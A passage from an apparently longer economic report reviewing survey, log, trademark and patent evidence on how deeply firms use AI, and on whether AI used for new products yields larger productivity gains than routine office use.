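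The supplement also covered what workers do with AI. Bonney and colleagues report that workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used AI in a business function. This is puzzling, because an employee who uses AI for work presumably uses it in some business function, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

Timing may explain part of the gap, since the supplement asked about a six-month period and the regular BTOS question asks about two weeks. But Bonney and colleagues also found firms where workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it, as would happen if the plumbing wholesaler's owner considered the chatbot his staff's own business. They also found firms that used AI although no worker did, perhaps because software chose the delivery routes without anyone prompting it. If 15% of firms had both kinds of use, for example, 8% would have only worker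 use, 3% would have only firm use, and 26% would have at least one kind.

When firms are weighted by employment, the share whose workers use AI rises to 41%. The same share of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but the two figures are still not quite consistent, because probably not everyone at those firms used it.

The workers mostly used AI for ordinary office work. Writing or editing was the most common use, at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). In 65% of firms, workers used AI for three tasks or fewer.

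The Bureau also asked whether AI augments tasks (helps people do them), replaces them or creates new ones. Bonney and colleagues found that 91% of adopters reported at least some augmentation and 66% reported only augmentation, so at most 34% had seen AI replace or create a task. Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said the number of tasks was small. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

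A new task does not necessarily lead to a new product. If the insurer hired someone to check AI's decisions on claims, it would have a new task but still sell the same policies.

Bonney and colleagues then used regressions, which estimate how two things vary together while holding others constant, to compare narrow and broad users. Firms tended to perform better commercially if they used AI in more functions, used it for more worker tasks or made more operational investment in it. The BTOS relies on qualitative questions, so "performance" is probably the respondent's own judgment. As with profits in the S&P 500 study, the result can't show whether the greater AI use or the better performance came first.

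In the regressions on jobs, firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report falling employment. Workers' use of AI for tasks had no significant link with job losses once the regression controlled for the other two measures. That makes sense if jobs disappear when managers reorganize a department around AI, rather than when employees start using chatbots by themselves. Only a small minority of firms reported any job losses, though.

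### Executives' hours and their firms' results

Yotzov and colleagues found a much higher adoption rate, 69%, but their evidence also suggests that use is shallow. They surveyed mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two-thirds of respondents used AI themselves in a typical week. Their use averaged 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

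An executive's habits are weak evidence of how the rest of the firm uses AI, because a finance chief might use it for an hour a week while the claims staff use it all day. *Mind the Gap* offers a better guide, estimating that American workers used generative AI for 5.2% of their work hours. Only 43% of them used it, so if users and non-users work similar hours, the average user spent about 12% of the week on it, or nearly five hours out of 40. That is three times as much as the executives, though still a minor part of the job.

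More than 90% of the executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the previous three years. At 89% of firms, AI had not changed productivity, which Yotzov and colleagues measured as sales per employee. If that 89% includes firms that don't use AI, the other 11% would be about 16% of the firms that do, still a small minority.

A firm may have gained from AI even if its executives see no effect. If employees spend 5% of their time using AI and get 25% more done in that time, output per employee rises by 1.25%. That gain would be hard to detect at a firm whose sales rise or fall by several percent a year for other reasons.

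The same executives expect gains of about that size in future. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Roughly half of the productivity gain would therefore come from dividing sales among fewer employees. American executives predicted a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. Yotzov and colleagues consider 1.4% sizable because productivity has long grown slowly in many rich countries, but the predicted gain is less than half a percent a year.

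Firms may underestimate how likely they are to adopt AI. In the spring of 2026, firms' answers to the BTOS implied that adoption would reach about 22% by the fall, according to Bonney and colleagues, but it reached 24.6%. It is much harder to check whether firms also underestimate how deeply they will use AI.

### Use of AI task by task

Data on functions and hours don't show how much of a particular kind of work involves AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking workers about individual tasks. (Bick and Blandin also worked on *Mind the Gap*.) The paper combines four rounds of an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, conducted from August 2025 to May 2026 with about 5,000 respondents in each round.

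Nobody could answer questions about thousands of possible tasks, so the researchers narrowed the list for each person. A worker first types in a job title, such as market research analyst. She then sees the ten tasks that rank as most important for that occupation in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. She ticks the ones she does, and then the ones for which she regularly uses generative AI. Workers ticked 4.7 tasks on average. The adoption rate for task *t* is

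*a*ₜ = (workers who use AI for task *t*) / (workers who do task *t*)

Among workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI to do so, the highest rate for any task. The rate was 55% for developing marketing plans. None of the respondents who drive trucks or collect samples from patients used AI for those tasks.

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks. It reaches 50% in only about 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks, and it did not exceed 70% for any task.

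AI adoption exceeded 70% in about one in six occupations, including software developers at 79%, because different people use AI for different parts of the same job. Suppose an occupation has three tasks, and half of its workers use AI for each. If workers who use AI for one task are no more or less likely to use it for another, only one in eight uses it for none of them, so the occupation's adoption rate is 87.5%. Yet half of the people doing any given task do it without AI.

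"Shallow" here describes the share of people doing a task who use AI for it, not how much each of them relies on it. If three out of ten bookkeepers let AI sort nearly all their invoices and the other seven sort theirs by hand, the rate for that task is 30%. If all ten use AI regularly, but only for the few awkward invoices, the rate is 100%, although AI does much less of the sorting.

These rates also feed into a simple model of what AI adds to output:

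gain = Σ *w*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *g*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is task *t*'s share of all work, *a*ₜ is its adoption rate, and *g*ₜ is how much more productive AI makes the workers who use it for that task. The figures in the following example are made up.

| Task | Share of work | Adoption rate | Gain for users | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Dealing with customers | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
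| Physical work | 50% | 0% | – | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | **2.3%** |

If everyone who writes reports started using AI to write them, the total would rise to 4.3% without AI spreading to any new task. The share of firms using AI would also stay the same if each firm already had one report writer using it.

The model resembles Castellacci's sum over applications, but it holds the list of tasks fixed, so AI can only help people do more of the same work. Bick and colleagues describe it as deliberately stylized and open to extension. In its current form, it suits routine use well but cannot represent a new service such as contract checking.

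A low rate doesn't always mean that AI is bad at a task. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with several "exposure scores", researchers' predictions of where AI could help most. Depending on the score, these explained 7% to 44% of the variation in use across tasks. Clerical and administrative workers used AI much less than the scores implied, and only 8% of receptionists and information clerks used it at all. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of these workers lack the technical skills, while others face rules on compliance or private data. If the rules are the main obstacle, a firm could deepen its use quickly by changing them.

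Their data also give some support to the idea that light use comes before heavier use. People with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and people whose jobs include tasks that suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues think that workers make a one-off effort to learn how to use AI and then apply it more widely. Some of this pattern could come from keen people who would have used AI for everything anyway. But factors likely to push people into using AI at work also predicted their use of it outside work, which is harder to explain by keenness.

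Learning of this kind can't replace a manager's decision to reorganize a department, though.

### More British adopters, but little more depth

In the United Kingdom, adoption has grown much faster than the measured depth of use. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the adoption rate doubled in about a year, from 16% to 32%. With samples of that size, chance could not produce such a large increase.

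Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped to run the earlier round in spring 2025, reported that an average of 30% of staff at adopting organizations used AI. That would have been only about 5% of all staff if adopters were of average size, and still only 15% if they employed half the workforce. By early 2026, about 36% of UK workers reported using AI, according to *Mind the Gap*. Growth over the year could explain some of the difference, but employers probably also missed much of their staff's AI use.

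The UK's statistical office, the ONS, has tracked depth of use for longer. Among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The average number of AI technologies each adopter used rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6.

In June 2026, 18% of these businesses used language models, 16% created visual content with AI, 12% used machine learning to process data, 6% used it to process images, 2% used robotics and 2% used other technologies. These shares add up to 56%, and 35% of the businesses used some form of AI, so adopters used an average of 1.6 technologies each. A firm that used only language models would score 1, even if it used them for nearly everything it did. The ONS accepts that this is an imperfect measure of intensity, but still infers that AI has had a limited transformative effect on most adopters so far.

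In June 2026 it therefore added more direct questions. Only 10% of adopters with at least ten employees reported using AI extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. Large businesses are more likely to adopt AI, but among adopters, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees reported extensive use, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. A two-person design studio can start using AI for most of its work in an afternoon, while a supermarket chain would have to change thousands of jobs. But large businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI, so their true figure could be higher.

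The ONS also found that in 15% of businesses, more than half of employees used AI in their daily work. As in the United States, few British firms reported job losses because of AI. Medium-sized businesses were the most likely to have cut staff for this reason, and just under 7% of them had.

Adoption can grow quickly without raising average depth, because newcomers lower the average. At least half of the adopters in the government's 2026 survey had started using AI within about the previous year, unless the mix of firms changed a great deal. The same effect may be lowering the ONS averages. If the 12% of businesses using AI in 2023 all continued, and the 23% that joined them now use 1.4 technologies each, as the first group once did, then the original adopters must now use about 2 each to bring the overall average to 1.6. Their average would have grown by around 40%, three times as fast as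 the overall average.

The same thing could be happening among workers. Bick and colleagues found that adoption at work rose between 2024 and May 2026, when it reached 45%, but users' average weekly hours with AI stayed flat. By contrast, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenAI's records for business customers, attributes the growth of ChatGPT Enterprise partly to more intensive use by existing adopters. Those customers chose to pay for a business product, however, and firms that use only free tools may behave differently.

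### How narrow use can still be important

Surveys have found adoption rates from 18% to 69%, but they also find that AI has so far changed little at most firms that use it. They measure depth by how much of a firm's activity involves AI, which can understate AI's importance when a firm depends heavily on a small part of its activity.

At a hypothetical estate agency with 20 employees, nearly everyone uses a chatbot, for everything from property descriptions to expense claims. A hypothetical veterinary laboratory of the same size uses AI only to read slides of blood samples, which lets it sell vets one-hour results, which it could not do before. One technician checks the slides that are difficult for the AI.

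| | Estate agency | Veterinary laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in which the firm uses AI | 6 | 1 |
| Employees who use AI | 18 | 1 |
| Total hours employees spend using AI each week | 54 | 2 |
| Share of revenue that would stop without AI | 0% | 60% |

The agency is far ahead of the laboratory in the number of functions, staff and hours that involve AI. In the Census figures, the laboratory and the plumbing wholesaler would both be among the 57% of adopters that use AI in three or fewer functions. But the laboratory would lose most of its income if its AI stopped working, while the agency's staff would go back to writing property descriptions themselves.

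The agency may still gain more money from AI than the laboratory. If the chatbot saves its staff 30 hours a week and an hour of their time costs $30, the agency saves about $47,000 a year. The laboratory might earn less than that from its one-hour results after paying for the AI and the technician. Knowing how widely each firm uses AI, or even how much of its revenue depends on AI, would not show which benefits more.

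Hours of use are becoming a weaker measure of how deeply firms use AI as they hand more work to agents. A programmer might spend five minutes describing a job to an agent and come back three hours later to working code. If she reports five minutes of AI use, the survey will leave out nearly all of the work that AI did. At Anthropic, where agents worked six hours for each hour that employees worked, the error could be very large. Few other firms are likely to be close to that ratio, but even a modest shift from chatbots to agents could leave reported hours flat while AI did much more of the work.

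Long hours of AI use can also be misleading. An employee who spends four hours correcting a chatbot's draft adds those hours to her firm's use of AI, even though she might have finished sooner by writing it herself.

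## How much AI use goes into new products

The veterinary laboratory with one-hour results is hypothetical, and nobody knows how many real adopters resemble it. Researchers have used surveys, registers of AI applications, chatbot logs, and trademark and patent filings to look for AI use in new products. Their results differ widely, in large part because they count different things.

### What European firms say they use AI for

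Eurostat's yearly survey covers seven purposes for which firms use AI, including research and development (R&D) or innovation. The EU figures given earlier don't include that purpose, but Ireland's do. In 2025, 5.4% of all enterprises in Ireland used AI for R&D or innovation, according to the country's statistical office, the CSO. The same share used it for marketing or sales, and for ICT services. Business administration was the most common purpose (7.8%), while accounting (4.7%), production (3.3%) and logistics (1.5%) were the least common.

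For every ten Irish firms that used AI for administration, about seven used it for R&D or innovation. That is more than we would expect if nearly all adopters were like the plumbing wholesaler. But a firm may tick "R&D" only because its designers tidy their meeting notes with a chatbot, and the contract-checking firm might tick only "production".

These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of firms using AI for new products. If every such firm ticked either R&D or production, and none ticked both, the share was at most 8.7% of Irish firms. That would be about 44% of adopters if Ireland's adoption rate is close to the EU average of 20%. The true share could be higher, since a software company might report its AI product under ICT services. The figures give no useful lower limit, because the firms that ticked R&D could in principle all be using AI there just for meeting notes.

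### A German survey that connected AI to sales

*Artificial intelligence and industrial innovation* (Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki, 2022) came closer to measuring AI use in products by linking AI to sales. It used the Community Innovation Survey, the EU's official innovation survey, which follows the Oslo Manual's definitions. Germany was the only EU country to add questions about AI to the 2018 round.

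About 8,800 German firms with at least five employees gave usable answers, a fifth of those in the sample, and 573 of them used AI. Innovative firms were more likely to respond, so the researchers interviewed 10,250 firms that had not responded and used the results to adjust the weights. The form was meant for someone who knew the firm's products, such as an innovation officer or, at smaller firms, the owner. Respondents filled in a grid showing which AI methods their firm used and where. They also reported the share of 2018 sales from products launched since 2016, and whether those products were new to the firm, to its market or to the world.

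In the first half of 2019, 5.8% of firms used AI. Of these, 60% used it in their products or services, 56% to automate processes, 34% to analyze data and 22% to deal with clients.

No other survey reports a share near 60% for anything resembling product use. One reason is that Rammer and colleagues counted only active use, so a firm whose office software happened to contain some AI was not an adopter. Another is that firms couldn't casually open a chatbot in 2019. A firm that made the effort to use machine learning probably had a particular job for it, and for many firms that job was in the product. The researchers also phoned the AI users to ask about their most important application, and 65% of the firms took part. About half described an application in production methods, services or product features, 37% one in administration and 21% one in R&D. The first group combines product features,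 such as those of a smart thermostat, with production methods, such as the use of a factory camera, so it can't confirm the 60%.

The figure can hardly apply to today's adopters. Sixty percent of 5.8% is about 3.5% of all firms. By 2025, Eurostat's survey put German adoption at 26%. If the share of firms with AI in their products had not grown at all since 2019, those firms would make up only about 13% of adopters. It has very likely grown, but it would have had to more than quadruple to keep up with the spread of AI in general. (The two surveys cover somewhat different industries and firm sizes, so this is rough arithmetic.)

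The sales figures are the most valuable part of the German survey.

| | Firms using AI | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Launched a new or improved product, 2016–2018 | 61% | 35% |
| Launched one that was new to the market | 19% | 9% |
| Launched one that was new to the world | 11% | 4% |
| Share of sales from new or improved products | 20.7% | 12.5% |
| Share of sales from products new to the world | 2.9% | 1.3% |

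AI users were more inventive than other firms, but they also differed in many other ways. Rammer and colleagues therefore compared AI users with non-users that had similar R&D, software and data skills, size, age and industry. In this comparison, AI users were 8.5 percentage points more likely to have launched a new product and 2.3 points more likely to have launched one that was new to the world, though they need not have used AI in those products.

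New products made up 20.7% of sales at firms using AI, an estimated 2.7 percentage points more than at similar firms that did not use it, though this difference was only just distinguishable from zero. If the estimate is right, about an eighth of the AI users' new-product sales was associated with AI, and they would have been expected to make the rest without it. Products new to the world made up 2.9% of AI users' sales. The difference from similar firms was 1.3 points, or nearly half of that share, and the evidence for it was stronger.

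Scaled up to all of Germany, the 2.3 points amount to about 400 firms, or 3% of all firms with a product new to the world. Rammer and colleagues linked 18% of the sales of such products, or €16.1 billion in 2018, to AI. The share of sales is much higher than the share of firms mainly because large firms were much more likely to use AI.

Rammer and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these sales. Of the AI users, 27% had started only in 2018 or 2019, too late to have used AI in a product launched in 2016. The researchers repeated the analysis with results for the following year and reached similar conclusions, which slightly reduces this concern. Ambitious management could still be the reason that a firm both uses AI and develops new products.

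The survey also provides evidence on co-invention. Among the AI users, 60% relied mainly on AI that others had developed. These firms were 12 percentage points more likely than similar firms without AI to have launched some new product, but not measurably more likely to have launched one that was new to the world. Firms that mainly developed their own AI showed the opposite pattern. Rammer and colleagues suggest that a supplier will usually sell the same AI to other customers, which makes a world first unlikely.

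These findings predate generative AI. A firm that bought an image-recognition system in 2018 could use it for roughly what its maker had in mind, but firms can now rent a language model and build services its developer never thought of. Bought AI may therefore lead to original products more often now, but the 2018 survey can't show whether it does.

### Counting applications instead of firms

Castellacci sorted two collections of AI applications by objective: 33 corporate cases that the World Economic Forum selected for its 2025 showcase, and 1,140 records from the US government's AI inventory.

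| Objective | Corporate showcase | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 54% | 72% |
| Market | 24% | 6% |
| Search | 22% | 22% |

The corporate percentages are based on very few cases. Twenty-four percent of 33 is eight applications, so reclassifying two would move the figure by six points. Selection is a larger problem. The Forum chose organizations for demonstrated and measured impact, and companies are unlikely to enter routine uses such as editing emails. That probably makes market and search uses look more common than they are. But requiring measured results could also favor efficiency uses, because it is much easier for a company to time a process before and after a change than to prove that AI led to a discovery. We can't tell from the showcase which effect is larger.

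The federal inventory doesn't have this problem, since agencies have to report whatever AI they use, but it has other limitations. Only about a third of its records had enough information for Castellacci to classify them, and he inferred the objectives himself. More importantly, agencies are not firms and have no sales to increase, so "market" here means services to the public. Some agencies exist largely to do science, which few companies do, so the 22% for search is very weak evidence about a typical business. Strict rules on data and security may also push agencies toward internal uses.

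In the federal records, about 85% of generative AI applications were for efficiency, 9% for market objectives and 6% for search, compared with about 58%, 6% and 36% of analytical AI applications. If companies resemble agencies in this respect, the arrival of chatbots would have shifted their mix toward routine use, which is consistent with the German arithmetic. About half of the roughly eight generative cases in the corporate showcase were for efficiency, but they are hand-picked and far too few to contradict the federal pattern.

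The market objective includes advertising for old products, so it isn't the same as use for new products. A count of applications also doesn't measure how much people use them. In a register, a chatbot that helps 50,000 staff write memos counts as one application, and so does a model that a few biologists use to map plover habitat. A register can therefore make specialized uses look like a far larger part of people's daily work than they are.

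### What people do with ChatGPT at work

Usage logs, by contrast, are good for measuring how often people use AI. Chatterji and colleagues analyzed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to large organizations. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the others were its paid contractors. The amount of text the product generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that were already customers in June 2025, it rose about fourfold, which accounts for roughly half of the total growth.

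Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average organization, executives 9%, finance and accounting staff 5%, marketing and communications staff 5%, and sales staff 4%. Many users had missing or uninformative job titles. The researchers also don't know how many people each organization employs in each role, so these figures don't show whether engineers are more likely to use AI than accountants.

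Early-career workers sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average user at the same organization, while executives sent fewer. These differences don't directly show what people used AI for, because a trainee might be working on a new product and an executive answering emails.

An automated system sorted about 8.7 million messages from a smaller group of 973 organizations into 60 task categories. In a given week, more than half of users did documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. Drafting messages, looking up facts, research, planning, marketing and legal work were also common. Writing and technical work made up a large share of all messages. Many users did market research or asked legal questions, but these uses accounted for relatively few messages.

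None of the 60 categories is for developing a product, and it would be hard to add one because the purpose of a request depends on what the user does with the output afterward, which the log doesn't record. For example, someone at a pump manufacturer might ask ChatGPT to make two pages of instructions clearer. The pages could be a memo telling warehouse staff where to stack boxes or the manual for a pump that goes on sale next month, and either could count as documentation and technical writing. Similarly, a programmer could use the same kind of message to fix the payroll system or an app that the firm sells.

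Among US listed companies, the median R&D budget was $113 million for firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise and $10 million for those that had not. Most of that difference is probably due to size, as the adopters' median revenue was also about 11 times as high. After adjusting for size and industry, Chatterji and colleagues still found that firms with more accumulated R&D per employee were somewhat more likely to adopt. Firms that develop many products are thus overrepresented among the customers, but their staff may also use ChatGPT for routine tasks such as writing emails.

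The data exclude the API, the connection through which a company's own software sends requests to OpenAI's models. This is the most serious gap for measuring product use, because even a perfect classification of every message would miss much of the AI that works inside products. The contract-checking service, for example, would run on the API. If its staff used ChatGPT Enterprise to write letters to landlords, the logs would include those letters but not the contracts that customers pay the firm to check.

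### Trademarks and patents

Researchers can look for the products themselves in trademark records. A firm registering a trademark has to describe the goods and services the trademark will cover, and trademark offices publish these descriptions. Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data*, searched the descriptions for terms such as "neural network" and "driverless", and counted a trademark as an AI trademark if its description contained at least one. One of their examples is CVskiller, a service that uses AI to assess the skills in job applicants' CVs.

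They checked the word list against a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and the two agreed on 99% of trademarks. That is less impressive than it sounds, because AI trademarks are rare. If each method had labeled 2% of trademarks as AI completely at random, they would still have agreed about 96% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

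The two methods agree on 99% of trademarks, compared with the 96.1% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Castaldi and colleagues reported the same value and describe it as substantial agreement. They also examined 200 trademarks on which the methods disagreed, and sided with the word list 81% of the time. The list seems good enough to show broad patterns, though a fair number of individual labels will be wrong.

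From 2014 to 2023, 215 Italian firms filed AI trademarks at the EU's trademark office. Only 35 firms applied for an AI patent, and four firms did both. Fewer than ten firms a year filed AI trademarks early in the period, but the number rose after 2018 to nearly 60 a year, or about 3% of all firms filing trademarks. The number filing AI patents hardly changed.

The sample contained more than 397,000 companies, so about one in 1,850 filed an AI trademark during the decade. In 2025, 16.4% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The two figures cover different years and firm sizes, and the trademark data end about a year after ChatGPT's release. But those differences can't explain a gap of about 300 to one. Either very few Italian adopters sell AI products, or most AI products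 never lead to an AI trademark filing.

The second explanation must account for much of it. The textbook publisher could launch its AI tutor under its existing brand without filing anything. A firm that sells only in Italy could register its brand with the national office instead of the EU's, and firms don't have to mention AI in the description just because the product uses it.

Trademarks can also overstate how much AI firms use in their products. Applicants may list goods they only hope to sell, or mention AI to impress competitors and analysts. Mundys, a motorway and airport company, had 14 AI trademarks, the most of any firm, and no other trademarks. These could cover 14 AI products, or several versions of a brand that reuse one long description.

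An AI trademark indicates that a firm intends to sell something involving AI, which is more relevant to this section's question than anything in the chatbot logs. But it doesn't show that the product is original. Castellacci treats these trademarks as a sign of a new application, but a firm that copied the contract-checking service would need a brand name too.

Patents record inventions, which don't always lead to sales. A car-parts maker might patent a way of spotting faulty castings and use it only in its own factory. The contract-checking firm, which rents its model, might have nothing to patent. In the German survey, only 30% of the AI-using firms relied on patents to protect any of their intellectual property. Counting only patents would also miss most of the services. Advanced manufacturing made up 31% of the Italian firms with AI patents but 18% of those with AI trademarks, while digital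 services made up 17% and 35%.

AI patents and AI trademarks are both very rare, but a firm with one was far more likely than an ordinary firm to have the other. Four of the 35 firms with AI patents also had an AI trademark. If the two were unrelated, the expected rate would be about one in 1,850, so practically none of the 35 would have had one. This is evidence against the conclusion Castaldi and colleagues draw from the small overlap, that the two are probably substitutes and a firm tends to pursue one instead of the other.

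### What range the evidence allows

Two of these sources suggest that roughly 13% to 44% of adopters have at least one product use. The lower figure is calculated from the German data and assumes that the firms with AI in their products in 2019 still have it and that no others have added it. The upper figure is a ceiling from the Irish data. It counts every firm that ticked R&D or production as having a product use, so the lower half of the range seems more plausible. Because the range combines two countries and relies on several assumptions, a proper survey could easily produce a figure outside it.

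Even a reliable figure of this kind would give the share of firms that use AI for new products, not the share of AI use that goes into them. Suppose a quarter of adopters use AI for new products, and their staff spend a fifth of their AI time on that work. If total staff time with AI is the same at every adopter, only 5% of AI time across all adopters goes into new products.

Measuring use by the amount of text that AI processes could give a very different result, because AI inside a product can run without the firm's staff. If the contract-checking service reads 10,000 contracts a month at 5,000 words each, it processes 50 million words. The three people at the plumbing wholesaler might put 190,000 words of email through their chatbot in the same month. Even if only one adopter in 100 were like the contract-checking firm and the other 99 were like the wholesaler, product use would account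 for nearly three-quarters of the text.

These numbers are invented, and none of the sources above contains the real ones. AI developers could at least measure how much text their customers' software sends through the API, but they would struggle to tell whether it came from a new service or an insurer's rebuilt claims department, because both send thousands of documents.

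## Whether product uses bring larger gains than routine uses

In the invented economy B described earlier, new products made up 40 of the 600 AI applications but produced $16 million of the $26.4 million gain. A real economy would resemble economy B only if a typical new product were worth far more than a typical routine use. Nobody has sorted the AI uses of a large sample of firms into routine and product uses and compared what each kind earned. The closest study to a direct test is a survey in which American finance chiefs reported why their firms had invested in AI and what they thought it had done for the business.

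### What finance chiefs credit to AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives from around the end of 2025. Most were chief financial officers on the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million.

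About 59% of the firms had spent money on AI in the previous year and 85% expected to do so in the next, though most of the amounts were small. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 in 2026, and the median larger firm planned to spend $300,000. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of planned spending at small firms and 54% at large ones.

The executives estimated how much AI had changed various results at their firms in 2025 and how much it would change them in 2026. They chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints.

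| Average change credited to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from new products | +0.4% | +1.2% | +1.0% | +1.7% |
| Total revenue | +0.5% | +1.8% | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| Employment | 0.0% | +0.1% | 0.0% | −0.7% |

The question about new products asked how much revenue from those products would change. They are only part of what a firm sells, so the top two rows don't show that new products account for most of the extra revenue. If new products make up 20% of sales, as they did at German firms using AI in 2018, then 1.7% more revenue from them adds only about 0.3% to total revenue. Large firms would then expect most of their 1.8% increase to come from products they already sell. Some executives may instead have given the change as a share of total revenue, and the published averages can't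 show how many did.

Baslandze and colleagues calculated each firm's productivity gain from two of these answers:

productivity growth due to AI = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

A firm that credits AI with 3% more revenue and 3% fewer employees therefore has a gain of 6%. The average gain was 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026, but the median was zero in both years, so a minority of firms accounted for the whole average gain. This fits fairly well with Yotzov and colleagues' finding that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity.

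When the executives estimated the change in output per worker directly, they gave higher figures, averaging 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the kind of delay the J-curve describes, in which staff already work faster but the resulting revenue has not yet arrived. The executives' estimates would also be higher if they were simply optimistic about AI.

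The calculated gains also look very large relative to the spending. A firm with the median revenue of $46 million and the average expected gain of 1.8% would take in about $830,000 more a year with the same staff, while the median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI. That figure leaves out some things, such as the time staff spend learning to use AI. Even so, either AI brings in far more than firms spend on it, or some executives are crediting it with sales their firms would have made anyway.

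### Which motives go with higher productivity

Executives whose firms had invested in AI rated the importance of several motives for doing so on a scale from 0 to 4. Improving production efficiency had the highest average, 2.9. Developing or improving products averaged 2.3, and reducing labor costs averaged 2.0.

The researchers then ran a regression of each firm's productivity growth on eight of these motives together. In simplified form,

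*g* = *s* + Σ *β*ₘ × *D*ₘ + *u*

Here *g* is the firm's productivity growth due to AI, *s* is a constant for its sector, and *D*ₘ is 1 if the executive rated motive *m* very or extremely important and 0 otherwise. *β*ₘ is the extra growth associated with that motive when the other motives stay the same, and *u* is the growth that the motives and the sector don't explain.

The main results give every firm equal weight. In their *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026), Baslandze and colleagues also weighted firms by employment and adjusted the sample to match the country's mix of sectors and firm sizes. The table shows both sets of estimates for four of the motives, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

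| Motive for investing in AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | 2026 (expected), employment-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Reaching or serving customers | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.6* |
| Improving production efficiency | −0.2* | +1.0 | −0.4* |
| Reducing labor costs | +0.2* | +0.4* | +2.2 |

Baslandze and colleagues conclude that the early gains come mainly from innovation and from reaching customers. Product development has the most consistent record in the table, and cutting labor costs has no clear link with productivity in the unweighted results. These results somewhat support the view that product uses bring larger gains than routine uses.

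This is weaker evidence for larger gains from product uses than it looks, partly because one of the two motives linked to higher revenue per employee mostly describes routine use. The examples that respondents saw for "reaching or serving customers" were marketing, customer interaction and after-sales support. A shop that buys a chatbot to answer questions about its kettles has this motive, even though its products haven't changed. Yet in the unweighted results, this motive had about as strong a link to revenue per employee as product development did. The pattern may be better described as a link between higher revenue per employee and any aim that could raise sales.

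The survey also does not show that product development brings larger gains than production efficiency in 2026. The estimates are 1.2 points for product development and 1.0 for production efficiency, with standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 0.4 and 0.5, so the 0.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 2025 estimates are one point apart, which is harder to attribute to chance.

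But the 2025 result for product development depends on how the sample is weighted. It fell from +0.8 to −0.1 when the researchers weighted the sample only to match the country's firms by sector and size. With employment weights, the expected gain for 2026 was almost as high for cutting labor costs as for developing products. Firms with many employees have more to gain from needing fewer of them, so the best use of AI may depend on a firm's size.

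The regression covers about 350 to 370 firms. Motives and sectors together explain only 6% of the variation in productivity growth between firms for 2025 and 13% for 2026.

A firm's motive for investing in AI can also differ from how it uses AI. A finance chief may have approved the spending in the hope of new products while the staff mainly use AI to write emails. But asking about motives keeps firms that tried to develop a product and failed in the sample, whereas a study of successful products would leave them out.

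### What revenue per employee leaves out

Measuring productivity as revenue per employee favors product uses. A new product brings in revenue, but a routine use that saves money without cutting jobs changes neither revenue nor employment. In a hypothetical example, two firms each have 100 employees and $20 million in revenue.

| | Routine use | Product use |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Replaces an outside translation agency | Runs a new service for customers |
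| Change in revenue | $0 | +$400,000 |
| Change in spending on suppliers, including AI | −$300,000 | +$250,000 |
| Change in employment | 0 | 0 |
| Measured productivity gain | 0% | 2% |
| Extra profit | $300,000 | $150,000 |

The product use looks better by revenue per employee, the survey's measure, but the routine use earns twice as much profit. Baslandze and colleagues warn that revenue can mislead in this way when AI changes what a firm spends on inputs. Revenue per employee also doesn't include savings on non-labor costs, so the lack of a link between productivity and the motive of reducing those costs is weak evidence that such uses bring no gains.

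Revenue per employee also rises if a firm charges more. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms in which only intensive AI users expected to raise their selling prices, by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users. Customers may be paying for better products, or the firms may have found it easier to pass on their costs.

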